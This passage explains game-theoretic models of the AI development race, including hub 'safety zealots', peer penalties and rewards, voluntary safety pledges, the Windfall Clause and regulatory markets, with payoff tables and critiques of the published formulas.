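Cimpeanu and colleagues also tested the effect of "safety zealots", developers who always play Safe and never copy anyone. They added zealots starting with the best-connected developers, until a tenth of the population were zealots. In the short race's dilemma zone, at a setback probability of 0.5, Unsafe play fell sharply once the best-connected developers were zealots, and adding more reduced it only a little further. When the researchers started with less connected developers instead, Unsafe play did not fall sharply. In a well-mixed population, turning a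 tenth of developers into zealots had very little effect on the rest.

A regulator could therefore do a lot by supervising a few hubs, if such a network exists. At a setback probability of 0.1, where Unsafe play is better for the developers, Safe hubs suppressed it more gradually. Cimpeanu and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy is fairly harmless when the risk is unknown. Giving the zealots extra speed or very large payoffs helped only slightly more.

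In the long race, a single zealot, 0.1 per cent of the population, was enough to make everyone Safe in most runs when placed in the largest hub. That helps if the risk is high, but it also happened where developers would have earned more by playing Unsafe. With a setback probability of 0.1 and a detection probability of 0.6, the published payoffs give 1.15 per round if all play Unsafe and 1 if all play Safe. One very cautious hub could therefore have the same effect as over-regulation, even with no regulator.

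### A handful of leaders

The network study fits an industry in which some companies compete in many markets and others in only a few, one of the examples Cimpeanu and colleagues give. A hub with 40 links can win 40 separate prizes. By contrast, a handful of laboratories competing for one general-purpose technology are all in a single race, and the first to finish takes the only prize. With five laboratories and s = 1.5, Safe play prevails only when the probability of a setback is above 0.94.

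Leading laboratories also watch one another closely, so the network among them is probably close to well-mixed, and zealots have little influence in a well-mixed network. Every race in the network study has two developers, so the study doesn't show whether hubs would still promote safety in races among five.

Leaders could still be hubs for the many smaller companies that compete with them in particular products or follow their example. For this to hold, companies would have to compete with the same companies that influence them, as they do in the simulations. In practice, a start-up can copy a leader's methods without competing with it, and a leader's wealth may persuade others to copy its speed instead of its precautions.

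The best regulation depends on which of these descriptions is more accurate. If the leaders are hubs in separate races, making one or two of them Safe could change how many others behave. If they are all in the same short race, a rule that binds only one leader takes that company out of contention while the others keep competing for the prize, so the rule has to cover every developer that could win.

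## When do penalties and rewards help, and when do they backfire?

In the baseline race, a Safe developer can respond to an Unsafe rival only by copying it. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, which Han, Pereira, Lenaerts and Santos published in *PLOS ONE* in 2021, adds developers who can change a rival's speed. A Punisher always plays Safe and slows down any rival that played Unsafe in the previous round. A Rewarder always plays Safe and speeds up any rival that played Safe. Punishing or rewarding a rival also slows down the developer that does it.

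The incentives act on speed because, in a short race, speed determines who gets the prize and how soon. Adding detection to the new model did not change its results.

In practice, a company could slow a careless rival by reporting its misconduct to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to collaborate or share knowledge with it. It could reward a careful one with support, technical knowledge or staff. Shared safety benchmarks and joint red-teaming could also be rewards if they save participants time. The model assumes that a developer sees its rival's behaviour one round later, and that its response works every time. A real company may not know whether a rival has skipped a safety test, and a report to the authorities slows the rival only if they act on it.

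### The condition for penalties

Write s_β for the change in the rival's speed and s_α for the speed that the Punisher or Rewarder gives up. An ordinary Safe developer has a speed of 1. Consider first a penalty that costs the Punisher as much speed as it takes from the rival, so that s_α = s_β. The Unsafe rival completes s steps in the first round, before the penalty starts, and s − s_α in each later round. It therefore finishes after

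r = (W − s_α)/(s − s_α)

rounds. With W = 100, s = 1.5 and s_α = 1.125, that is about 264 rounds instead of 67. The rival still wins, since the Punisher has slowed itself as well, but the prize is now spread over four times as many rounds.

In a short race we can again count only the prize, in units of B/W. A Punisher gets 1/2 against another Punisher and nothing against Always Unsafe. Always Unsafe gets (1 − p_r)s/2 against its own kind and (1 − p_r)W/r against a Punisher. Adding up each strategy's payoffs, the Punisher risk-dominates Always Unsafe when

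p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r).

Without a penalty, r is W/s and the condition is the baseline, 1 − 1/(3s). If the penalty is large enough to stop the rival altogether, 2W/r falls to zero and the condition becomes 1 − 1/s, the lower edge of the dilemma zone. The table lists intermediate values for s = 1.5 and W = 100.

| Speed lost by each side | Rounds until the Unsafe rival finishes | Punisher risk-dominates Always Unsafe above p_r = |
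|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 198 | 0.60 |
| 1.125 | 264 | 0.56 |
| 1.4 | 986 | 0.41 |
| 1.5 or more | never | 0.33 |

The paper's preprint gives the last term of the formula as 2Wr, which would put the threshold above 0.9999 and make the penalty useless. The inequality behind the formula gives 2W/r, and only that term produces the two limits shown in the paper's chart. Both the preprint and the journal article also say that the condition is easier to meet when r is small. The formula implies that it is easier when r is large, and so does the advice that follows in both texts, to slow the rival as much as possible.

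### Why a costly penalty can work

At a speed loss of 1.125, the Punisher's own speed is −0.125, so it moves backwards for as long as it keeps punishing, giving up its own project to delay its rival's. The payoffs per round at a setback probability of 0.6 show why this can still be worthwhile.

| | Against Punisher | Against Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher | 51 | −1.0 |
| Always Unsafe | 16.8 | 30.8 |

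An ordinary Safe developer earns 0.6 against an Unsafe rival, because it has already lost the prize. If it punishes the rival, its payoff falls to −1.0, a loss of 1.6, while the rival's payoff falls from 61.0 to 16.8, a loss of 44. Both lose the same amount of speed, but the Unsafe developer's loss of payoff is almost 28 times as large.

Standard cooperation games have no such imbalance, because both sides' losses are measured in the same units. In the prisoner's dilemma that Han and colleagues used in 2024 to study social welfare, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a defector facing a cooperator gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. If punishing reduces the punisher's payoff by one unit, punishers risk-dominate defectors only when the penalty reduces the defector's payoff by more than three. In the race, a penalty can improve safety even when it slows the rival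 less than it slows the Punisher.

When the setback probability is 0.6, penalties also turn the race from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, with one equilibrium in which everyone is a Punisher and another in which everyone is Unsafe. No developer among Punishers gains by switching to Unsafe, because its payoff would fall from 51 to 16.8.

### Free riders on the penalty

Winning a comparison with Always Unsafe doesn't ensure that Punishers spread. The first Punisher in an Unsafe population earns −1.0 while everyone else earns about 30.8, and Punishers do better only once they make up about 48 per cent of the population. If they take over, there are no Unsafe developers left to punish, so an Always Safe developer earns exactly as much as a Punisher. The population can then drift by chance from Punishers to Always Safe, and once no Punishers remain, Unsafe play returns. The paper describes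 this as a cycle.

The cycle greatly weakens the effect of the penalty. In a calculation from the published payoffs, with 100 developers and β = 0.01 (the paper's usual value), Punishers reduce the share of time that the whole population is Unsafe from 96 per cent to 44 per cent when the setback probability is 0.75. When the probability is 0.6, which is also above the threshold of 0.56, the share stays above 99 per cent, because an Always Safe population is then easy to invade and Unsafe play returns far sooner than Punishers can remove it. With β at 0.1, even the improvement at 0.75 disappears, because developers then hardly ever copy a strategy that is doing worse, and Punishers do worse at first.

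An equal-cost penalty also relies on measuring payoff per round, because the Unsafe rival still wins the same prize, only later. If developers compared total payoff per race, the delay would hardly reduce the rival's payoff, and the threshold would stay at two thirds, as it is without a penalty. The delay also doesn't make the technology safer, because the slowed developer plays Unsafe for 264 rounds instead of 67 and has the same overall chance of a setback.

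### The condition for rewards

A Rewarder raises a Safe rival's speed from 1 to 1 + s_β. Two Rewarders speed each other up, so each moves at 1 + s_β − s_α and gets half the prize. Against Always Unsafe, a Rewarder has nobody to reward and does no better than Always Safe. It risk-dominates Always Unsafe when

p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s).

A reward that slows the giver as much as it speeds up the recipient does not change the baseline threshold of 0.78. A reward helps only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses, whereas a penalty can help even if it slows its target no more than it slows the punisher. In the paper's example of a very efficient reward, the giver loses 1.5 in speed and the recipient gains 3, which lowers the threshold to 0.44 for s = 1.5.

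These effects are large. With this reward, two Rewarders each move two and a half times as fast as ordinary Safe developers. That could be realistic if companies share knowledge, since a company can explain in a week a method that took it a year to find. It is less realistic if they lend staff, because an engineer on loan to a rival isn't working on their own company's projects.

The reward's weakness is that it helps anyone who plays Safe, including those who give nothing back. The payoffs per round for the same reward, at a setback probability of 0.75, are:

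| | Against Always Safe | Against Always Unsafe | Against Rewarder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 51 | 0.6 | 401 |
| Always Unsafe | 38.1 | 19.3 | 38.1 |
| Rewarder | 1 | 0.6 | 126 |

An Always Safe developer that meets a Rewarder moves at four times its normal speed and takes the whole prize, so Always Safe replaces Rewarders almost as soon as it appears among them. But Always Unsafe developers can invade an Always Safe population, and Rewarders can then invade the Always Unsafe population because two Rewarders who meet earn so much. The population therefore cycles from Always Safe to Always Unsafe to Rewarder and back to Always Safe.

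Rewarders are usually rare in this cycle, but they help end periods of Unsafe play. In the example, the population consists of Rewarders only about 0.2 per cent of the time, yet the time it spends all Unsafe falls from 96 to about 20 per cent. A penalty with the same cost and effect, which stops both sides completely, reduces it only to about 31 per cent. The paper also reports that rewards reduce Unsafe play more than penalties in this case.

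Over most of the dilemma zone, however, penalties reduce Unsafe play at least as much as rewards do. Rewards do better only when they are both costly and highly efficient. When a population includes both Punishers and Rewarders, Punishers tend to replace Rewarders because they accept rewards without giving any. The outcome is much the same as with Punishers alone.

### How a cheap penalty causes over-regulation

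Suppose now that slowing a rival is cheap. A Punisher gives up 0.25 of its speed and takes 1 from an Unsafe rival. It then moves at 0.75 and the rival at 0.5, so the Punisher wins. At a setback probability of 0.1, well inside the innovation zone, the payoffs per round are:

| | Against Punisher | Against Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher | 51 | 76.6 |
| Always Unsafe | 1.6 | 69.3 |

A developer now earns more by punishing than by playing Unsafe, whichever of the two its rival chooses. But when everyone punishes, each developer earns 51, compared with 69.3 if everyone played Unsafe. The penalty has created a new prisoner's dilemma in which punishing is the equivalent of defecting. Developers who imitate successful rivals end up punishing, which leaves them about 26 per cent worse off.

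The paper presents this as over-regulation, although no government is involved. The baseline model showed only that suppressing Unsafe play when risk is low would reduce developers' payoff. In the new model, imitation suppresses Unsafe play, as long as penalties set the Punisher back only slightly and hurt its rival enough for the Punisher to overtake it. The paper contrasts this with ordinary cooperation games, where strong punishment does not generally have this effect.

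The next table shows the percentage of time that the whole population is Unsafe under each incentive, calculated from the published payoffs with 100 developers, s = 1.5 and β = 0.01.

| Setback probability | No incentive | Penalty, cost 1.125 and effect 1.125 | Penalty, cost 0.25 and effect 1 | Reward, cost 1.5 and effect 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 9 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 100 | over 99 | 2 | over 99 |
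| 0.75 | 96 | 44 | 0.2 | 20 |

The penalty that takes little to impose nearly eliminates Unsafe play at every level of risk, even where Unsafe play is better for the developers. The reward does not change the outcome in the innovation zone, because at low risk Always Safe developers quickly displace any Rewarders, and Unsafe developers then quickly displace Always Safe ones.

For the same reason, the reward has almost no effect at a setback probability of 0.6, even though that is well above its threshold of 0.44. Even if the reward cost only 0.5 instead of 1.5, the population would still be all Unsafe more than 98 per cent of the time. The reward avoids over-regulation largely because it has little effect outside the upper part of the dilemma zone.

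Unsafe play may also no longer be the best outcome at low risk once such a reward exists. At a setback probability of 0.1, two Unsafe developers earn 69.3 each, but two Rewarders would earn 126 each. The group would do best if everyone played Safe and helped everyone else. The paper judges rewards by whether they preserve Unsafe play in the innovation zone, which leaves out this better outcome. Developers can't sustain this outcome through imitation, because those who accept help without giving any always earn more.

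The penalty that sets the Punisher back only slightly has a different weakness, because the Punisher profits from using it. An ordinary Safe developer earns 0.6 against an Unsafe rival, while one that can slow the rival with little loss to itself earns 76.6. A company with such a tool would want to use it on careful rivals too, and could easily present this as concern for safety. The paper acknowledges that developers may interfere with competitors for bad reasons, for example through cyber-attacks, but its model lets only Safe developers penalise, and only in response to Unsafe play. Han and colleagues likewise left the punishment of cooperators to later work.

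### Rewards when the risk is unknown?

*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* recommends rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and penalties when it is clear early on that the risk is high, as with new aircraft models, medical products and biotechnology. It cites the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology's effects become known only once people have used it widely, as a reason to expect the risk from AI to be unclear at first. According to the paper, this advice is consistent with the history of rewards in British innovation policy and with proposals for Covid-19 vaccines.

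The argument for rewards is that a mistaken penalty destroys useful innovation, while a mistaken reward does no harm. But a reward that fails to stop Unsafe play in the dilemma zone also has a downside, and the published payoffs let us compare the two. Suppose a regulator knows only that the setback probability is either 0.1 or 0.6, and can give developers the cheap penalty from the example. At 0.1, the penalty lowers their average payoff by about 17 per round. At 0.6, it raises it by about 20. On this measure, the penalty is worth having if the higher setback probability is more than about 46 per cent likely to be the true one. The reward in the table would make almost no difference in either case.

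This comparison counts only what developers earn. If each setback also harmed outsiders by as much as the prize is worth, the cheap penalty would lower welfare by about 3 at the lower risk and raise it by about 108 at the higher one. The penalty would then be worthwhile if the chance that the higher risk is the true one were more than about 3 per cent. The case for rewards under uncertainty is therefore only as strong as the case for a large innovation zone. That zone shrinks or vanishes if one counts harm to the public, or if one uses the total prize instead of the prize per round.

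The advice fits best where failures mainly hurt the company responsible and finishing sooner is valuable. Where a failure could hurt many other people, uncertainty about the risk is a reason to prefer penalties. A regulator could also combine penalties with rewards, but the paper's model with both Punishers and Rewarders gives little reason to expect this to work better than penalties alone.

### Who pays for the incentive?

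In the race model, developers give up some of their own speed to punish or reward others, whereas a public body would need a budget. Han and colleagues found that in a prisoner's dilemma, peer punishment usually produced more cooperation than peer reward, but reward usually gave higher social welfare. Moderate public rewards gave positive welfare even when only 0.7 units reached the recipient for each unit spent, and welfare in that case was highest when about half the population cooperated.

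An institution may save money by choosing when to pay. Han reports in his 2022 review that schemes that invest only when the number of cooperators meets a set condition can outperform schemes that always pay. On networks, rewards can backfire because supporting cooperators in the wrong places gives defectors more to exploit. These results come from games of cooperation and fairness rather than the race, but this exploitation of cooperators resembles what happens to Rewarders.

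A regulator can also require a minimum level of safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a company that provides a language model to several competing businesses. The provider may invest too little in safety because it doesn't receive the full value its investment creates. A required minimum raises investment in safety, whether it applies to the provider or to the businesses. But strict rules reduce their profits, which might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy's model covers everyday failures such as toxic output or bad advice and excludes catastrophic risks, so it is closer to a market for ordinary AI products than to a race for supremacy.

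Regulation can also make products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models successive developers of the same system, with a regulator that sets a minimum level of safety. A weak minimum can lead to less safety than no regulation at all. Other minimums leave both developers better off than no regulation would, because each can rely on the other to do its part, and the gains are greatest when the rules cover the whole chain of development. Tsoy does not find the backfiring effect in his own model, which he attributes to its simplified costs and the lack of direct competition between the businesses that use the system. It is therefore uncertain whether the effect would occur in practice, but a regulator that chose a weak rule to avoid over-regulation might end up reducing safety.

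Regulators could also make developers compete for the reward. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes an auction in which companies submit their models to a regulator, which rewards those that comply better. In its tests, the auction raised compliance by more than 20 per cent and participation by 15 per cent compared with simpler mechanisms. An auction would avoid one weakness of the Rewarder, which is that it helps every Safe developer equally. But in a short race the reward would still have to be large compared with the prize for finishing first.

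A penalty that would deter Unsafe developers may never be applied if regulators are unwilling to enforce it. In *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), regulators bear one cost for inspecting developers properly and another for punishing those they catch. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) finds that regulators tend towards inaction as the cost of oversight rises, although they are more active when doing nothing would damage their reputation.

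Han concludes that simple penalties or rewards can't fully solve the problem when data on the risk are scarce, and proposes penalising only developers who break a voluntary safety pledge.

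## Can voluntary safety commitments avoid over-regulation?

A penalty for Unsafe play helps developers in the dilemma zone and hurts them in the innovation zone, so a regulator needs to know which zone an industry is in. Waiting for data may not help, because by the time the risk becomes clear, it may be too late to control the technology. David Collingridge described this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

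*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes letting two developers pledge to each other to play Safe before a race starts. The agreement holds only if both pledge. A developer that pledges and then plays Unsafe faces a penalty, while one that never pledged can play Unsafe without penalty. Whoever imposes the penalty needs to know only whether a developer broke its pledge, not how risky the technology is.

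### The five strategies

| Strategy | Pledges? | Against a rival that pledges | Against a rival that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient pledger | yes | Safe | Unsafe |
| Punishing pledger | yes | Safe, but slows down a rival that cheats | Unsafe |
| Cheat | yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | no | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Safe outsider | no | Safe | Safe |

The first two strategies are honest pledgers, which keep their pledge but play Unsafe if the rival refuses to pledge. An honest pledger knows before the race starts what its rival will do, whereas a Conditionally Safe player needs a round to find out and loses the prize in that round.

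The penalty works as in the earlier model of peer incentives. From the second round on, it reduces the cheat's speed by 1 and the punishing pledger's speed by either 0.3 or 1. The next table gives the payoffs per round when the punisher loses 0.3, with s = 1.5 and a setback probability of 0.6. The model can also deduct an amount from a player's payoff for pledging, but these figures leave that out.

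| | Lenient pledger | Punishing pledger | Cheat | Open risk-taker | Safe outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient pledger | 51 | 51 | 0.6 | 30.8 | 61.0 |
| Punishing pledger | 51 | 51 | 71.5 | 30.8 | 61.0 |
| Cheat | 61.0 | 1.7 | 30.8 | 30.8 | 61.0 |
| Open risk-taker | 30.8 | 30.8 | 30.8 | 30.8 | 61.0 |
| Safe outsider | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 51 |

### Who displaces whom

Suppose every developer is an open risk-taker and earns 30.8. The first developer to pledge meets no other pledgers, so it plays Unsafe and also earns 30.8. It loses nothing by going first, whereas a lone Always Safe developer would earn 0.6. Two honest pledgers earn 51 when they meet. With 100 developers and β = 1, the value in the paper's main charts, a single honest pledger's strategy has a 26 per cent chance of spreading to all the developers.

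Punishing pledgers then keep out cheats, who would earn only 1.7 against them. But the population can drift from punishing to lenient pledgers, just as it drifts from Punishers to Always Safe in the earlier model, and cheats can then invade. If punishing reduces the punisher's speed by only 0.3, punishing pledgers soon displace the cheats, because the punishing pledger slows to a speed of 0.7 and the cheat to 0.5, so the punishing pledger wins the race.

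At a setback probability of 0.1, two open risk-takers earn 69.3 each and two honest pledgers still earn 51. Pledgers can't punish an open risk-taker, because it never pledged, so one that appears among them earns 69.3 in every race and others copy it.

When the risk of a setback is 0.9, two honest pledgers earn 51 and two open risk-takers earn 7.7, so Safe play prevails. Han and colleagues write that Safe outsiders, who play Safe without signing the pledge, lead at high risk. By their own definitions, honest pledgers should do better, since they play Unsafe against a Safe outsider and take the prize whenever they avoid a setback. Everyone ends up playing Safe in either case, but it is odd that honest pledgers in the model treat a careful company that won't sign the same way as a reckless one.

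### Why the open risk-taker matters

An honest pledger and an open risk-taker earn the same against each other, because both play Unsafe. Which of them spreads therefore depends only on what each earns against its own kind. Pledging spreads when

51 > 77(1 − p_r),

or when the setback probability is above about 0.34. This is also the point above which all-Safe is better for the developers as a group. In the choice between pledging and open risk-taking, private and common interest coincide, and the dilemma zone disappears.

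Under an unconditional penalty, developers cannot play Unsafe without being exposed to it, so a penalty that is easy to impose spreads even at low risk and leaves them all worse off. Adding the open risk-taker strategy lets them play Unsafe without that exposure, which they do when the risk is low enough to make it worthwhile.

The next table shows the percentage of time the whole population plays Unsafe, calculated from the published payoffs with 100 developers and β = 1.

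| Setback probability | Cost 0.3, all Unsafe play punished | Cost 0.3, only cheats punished | Cost 1, all Unsafe play punished | Cost 1, only cheats punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 67 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pledges therefore help by preserving Unsafe play when risk is low, if punishing does little harm to the punisher, and by increasing Safe play in the dilemma zone, if it does a lot. Han and colleagues' charts show the same pattern, and the researchers report that it holds for weaker and stronger selection (β = 0.1 and β = 10).

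### Why cheats survive a weak penalty

A punishing pledger that gives up 1 in speed stops, while the cheat continues at half a step per round and wins the prize. At a setback probability of 0.6, the cheat earns 21.8 and the punishing pledger loses 1.0. Cheats still cannot spread in a population of punishing pledgers, who earn 51 against each other, but a punishing pledger that appears among cheats does badly, and nobody copies it.

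Once lenient pledgers have let cheats in, the population can move away from cheating only by drifting to open risk-taking, which can happen because cheats and open risk-takers earn the same. Honest pledgers can then displace the open risk-takers. The drift is slow, so the population consists of cheats about 65 per cent of the time.

A small cost of pledging would speed this up, because it would fall on cheats but not on open risk-takers. If every developer that pledges pays 0.1 per round, whether or not its rival accepts, the share of time in which everyone plays Unsafe falls from 67 to about 20 per cent. A registration fee or a compulsory audit could have this effect, provided that it didn't deter honest developers too.

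### Punishment by an institution

Han and colleagues also let an outside institution, such as the European Union or the United Nations, impose the penalty. Pledgers then don't punish cheats themselves, so none of them loses speed by punishing, and lenient pledgers can't free-ride on those who do. If the institution reduces a cheat's speed by 1 from the start, an honest pledger wins the race and earns about 102 per round, while the cheat earns 1.3.

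The results resemble those for peer punishment. If the institution penalises all Unsafe play, the penalty suppresses it in both the dilemma zone and the innovation zone. If the institution penalises only cheats, Unsafe play declines in the dilemma zone but survives in the innovation zone. Halving the penalty on all Unsafe play reduces over-regulation but makes Unsafe play more common in the dilemma zone. Han, Santos and colleagues chart this contrast between unconditional and conditional penalties over a range of speeds and risks in a later summary, *Voluntary safety pledges overcome over-regulation dilemma in AI development*.

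The institution costs nothing to run in this model, and Han and colleagues leave minimising its costs to later work. The institution probably needs less information about risk than an ordinary regulator, but more about what developers do.

### Can anyone verify a pledge?

Pledges achieve almost nothing without a penalty, because a cheat earns the same against a lenient pledger as Always Unsafe earns against Always Safe. At a setback probability of 0.6, a population with no punishing pledgers and no institution would be Unsafe about 99 per cent of the time. Han and colleagues therefore distinguish their proposal from soft law, such as professional guidelines and codes of conduct, which governments can't directly enforce.

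The model assumes that all cheating is detected. Suppose instead that an institution detects cheating in only some races, and then slows the cheater from the start as above. At a setback probability of 0.6, cheating on an honest pledger no longer benefits the cheater once the institution detects it in more than about one race in six. At 0.35, near the bottom of the dilemma zone, the institution has to detect cheating in about half of races. These requirements are modest if the pledge is to run a specified test before release, but harder to meet if it is a general promise to be careful, which two engineers could interpret differently.

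The penalty also has to come before the race ends. Han and colleagues point out that a vaccine developer needs official approval, and so evidence of safety, before it can earn the prize, whereas the winner of an AI race can usually deploy its product without approval. Wildeford writes in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that voluntary commitments can become industry best practice, which can then form the basis of negligence lawsuits. Such lawsuits are another possible penalty, but they normally follow damage. A court might also apply the industry's standard to companies that never pledged, which would limit the open risk-taker's freedom.

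### The threat to stop being Safe

Honest pledgers spread because they refuse to play Safe against anyone who won't pledge. If they played Safe against everyone, then at a setback probability of 0.6 an open risk-taker would earn 61 against them, while they would earn 0.6. The population would then be Unsafe about 99 per cent of the time, even with the cheap penalty for cheats.

Han and colleagues report in an appendix that safety is similar when pledgers play Safe even without an agreement. However, according to a chart caption, punishing pledgers still play Unsafe without one. The test therefore seems to change only the lenient pledgers' behaviour, and leaves in place the threat that restrains open risk-takers.

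A company may be unwilling to carry out this threat. Managers who take precautions because they fear an accident have no reason to fear it less when a rival refuses to sign. The threat also makes accidents more likely while some developers stay out, since each refusal makes two developers Unsafe instead of one.

A refusal to pledge could do more damage when there are more than two developers. Han and colleagues leave agreements among larger groups to later work, but the payoffs for the short race suggest what would happen if honest pledgers played Safe only when everyone in the group had pledged. Pledging would spread when the risk is above 1 − 1/s, or 0.33, for any number of developers. Without pledges, Safe play prevails among five developers only when the risk is above 0.94. But a larger group is more likely to include a developer that refuses, and in a single race one refusal would release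 the others from the agreement, so all of them would play Unsafe.

### Do developers know the risk?

Under the proposal, the regulator does not have to estimate the risk, but developers must still respond to it. In the model, the payoffs they compare already include the expected loss from setbacks. Real developers, like regulators, face the Collingridge dilemma. If a setback is rare, or comes only at the end of the first race of its kind, they have no failures to learn from.

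Suppose the setback probability is 0.6 but every developer believes it is 0.2. Each then expects to earn 61.6 if nobody pledges and 51 if everybody does, so nobody pledges and they earn 30.8 on average. An unconditional penalty would prevent this mistake. Voluntary pledges are better than a general rule if developers know more about the risk than the regulator does and have no strong tendency to underestimate it.

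### When open risk-takers harm others

Pledging spreads when the probability of a setback is above 0.34, because only then does it benefit developers. Harm to outsiders doesn't affect this threshold. If a setback harms outsiders by as much as the prize is worth, society is better off if all developers play Safe whenever the probability is above 0.11. Between 0.11 and 0.34, developers would stay out of the agreement even though society would be better off if they joined.

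In that range, an unconditional penalty would raise welfare, even if it looked like over-regulation to developers. Han and colleagues recommend letting companies opt out of safety agreements "without repercussion", which is reasonable only if the companies themselves bear most of the risk.

Commitments could stay voluntary while every Unsafe developer is made to pay for the harm it causes. If a setback costs outsiders five thirds of the prize, full liability alone makes Safe play prevail above a threshold of 0.24. Adding enforceable pledges lowers the threshold to 0.08, which is also where all-Safe becomes better for society. Liability makes developers take the harm into account, and the pledge lets them play Safe without losing the race. This still requires developers to be able to pay after a setback.

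### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed a different kind of pledge, the Windfall Clause, in 2020. Developers who sign it commit to donate a large share of any extreme profits from AI to good causes. They can still develop as fast as they like, but they have less to gain from beating the others.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds the proposal to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams give up safety to improve their chance of winning. Write τ for the share that the winner donates. Write e_wc for how bad a team considers the donation, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause multiplies the enmity between teams by

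(1 − τ) / (1 − τe_wc).

In a race between five teams that know each other's capabilities, with enmity at 1 and capabilities spread between 0 and 2, the probability of disaster is 67 per cent. If the winner donates half its profits and e_wc is 0.2, enmity falls to 0.56 and the probability of disaster falls to 49 per cent. Each team's expected payoff rises from 0.07 to 0.26 of the value of winning outright. If the winner donates all its profits, enmity falls to zero and all teams choose full safety.

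The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no team risks being the only one to donate. Teams benefit most from joining when the race is most dangerous. They rarely want to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities, which makes an early commitment more credible.

All of this depends on what developers think of the donations. If e_wc is 1, the clause doesn't change enmity. Developers in the baseline race care only about their own earnings, so the clause would reduce the prize for Safe and Unsafe winners by the same proportion. In a short race, the thresholds would hardly move unless the remaining prize was so small that income during the race began to matter.

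Han and colleagues argue that a Windfall Clause needs substantial legal infrastructure, whereas ordinary contracts could enforce safety pledges. But they also expect that a global race would require an international institution to support the sanctions. Checking whether a company has made the donation a Windfall Clause requires is easier than checking whether it has taken every safety precaution. But the donation is due only after the race, and O'Keefe and colleagues warn that the winner may by then be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. The sanction for breaking a safety pledge applies earlier, to a developer that hasn't won yet.

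## What happens when regulators and users follow incentives too?

A penalty for breaking a safety pledge works as a deterrent only if someone is willing to impose it. The models described so far assume that someone is, and the baseline race uses a fixed probability of detection. But inspectors cost money, and outsiders may not be able to tell which regulators are saving on them. Some later models therefore include regulators who copy their most successful peers, and users who decide whether to adopt a product.

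Regulation can fail because the rule is wrong, as when it suppresses Unsafe play in the innovation zone, or because nobody gains by enforcing a rule that is right.

### A market for regulators

In 2019 Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed regulatory markets for AI. Under their proposal, a government would set safety targets and require developers to buy oversight from licensed private regulators, who would compete to find better ways of checking. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) added such a market to the baseline race.

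The model has 50 developers and 50 regulators. A high-quality regulator pays for staff and tools that detect Unsafe play with probability 0.6. A low-quality regulator detects nothing. Without government money, being high-quality lowers a regulator's profit from 0 to −1. Two developers race under one regulator and can see its quality before they choose. Besides Always Safe and Always Unsafe, they can therefore use a third strategy, "Safe if watched", in which they play Safe only under a high-quality regulator.

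When a regulator catches an Unsafe developer, it cuts the developer's speed to half that of a Safe one, so a Safe rival wins two races out of three. Unlike the baseline race, the model also removes a caught developer's setback risk, as if the regulator had made it fix the fault.

The next table gives developers' payoffs per round in a short race in the dilemma zone, with a setback probability of 0.6 and s = 1.5. It leaves out market income.

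| | Low-quality regulator, rival Safe | Low-quality regulator, rival Unsafe | High-quality regulator, rival Safe | High-quality regulator, rival Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play Safe | 49 | −1 | 49 | 39 |
| Play Unsafe | 60 | 30 | 44 | 19 |

(The published formula for an Unsafe developer against a Safe one omits the speed advantage, but the paper's thresholds require it, so these figures include it.)

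Whatever its rival does, a developer does better by playing Unsafe under a low-quality regulator, as in the baseline race, and by playing Safe under a high-quality one. A high-quality regulator can therefore change what developers do, but it will seldom catch anyone playing Unsafe, because developers who expect such a regulator play Safe.

### Two ways to pay a regulator

Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay regulators. Under a bounty, a regulator gets a payment, g, only for catching Unsafe developers. Under a vigilant incentive, every regulator gets g, but the government takes it back if the regulator misses an Unsafe developer. If both developers in a race are Unsafe, the regulator has to catch both to keep the money. A high-quality regulator does this with probability 0.36.

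With g = 1.2, the regulators' payoffs are:

| Scheme and quality | Developers always Safe | Developers always Unsafe | Developers Safe if watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty, high quality | −1 | −0.28 | −1 |
| Bounty, low quality | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vigilant, high quality | 0.2 | −0.57 | 0.2 |
| Vigilant, low quality | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

The government pays the bounty only when a regulator catches an Unsafe developer. A high-quality regulator facing developers who are Safe if watched therefore earns nothing but still bears the cost of its tools. It does better by lowering its standards, and developers then return to Unsafe play. A bounty of 1.2 is also too small to cover the cost of high quality, even when every developer is Unsafe. The bounty would have to exceed 1.67, and regulators would still stop earning it as soon as developers responded. Bova and colleagues warn that regulators who stop improving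 their methods may then miss new risks, as credit rating agencies did before the financial crisis of 2007–8.

The vigilant incentive pays for deterrence whether or not there is anyone to catch. Against developers who are Safe if watched, a high-quality regulator keeps its payment and a low-quality one loses it. Writing r_h and r_l for the two regulators' profits before any incentive, and p_l for the low-quality regulator's chance of detecting Unsafe play, high quality pays when

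g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²).

Here r_h is −1, while r_l and p_l are both 0, so g must exceed 1. If the low-quality regulator could detect Unsafe play half the time, g would have to exceed 1.33.

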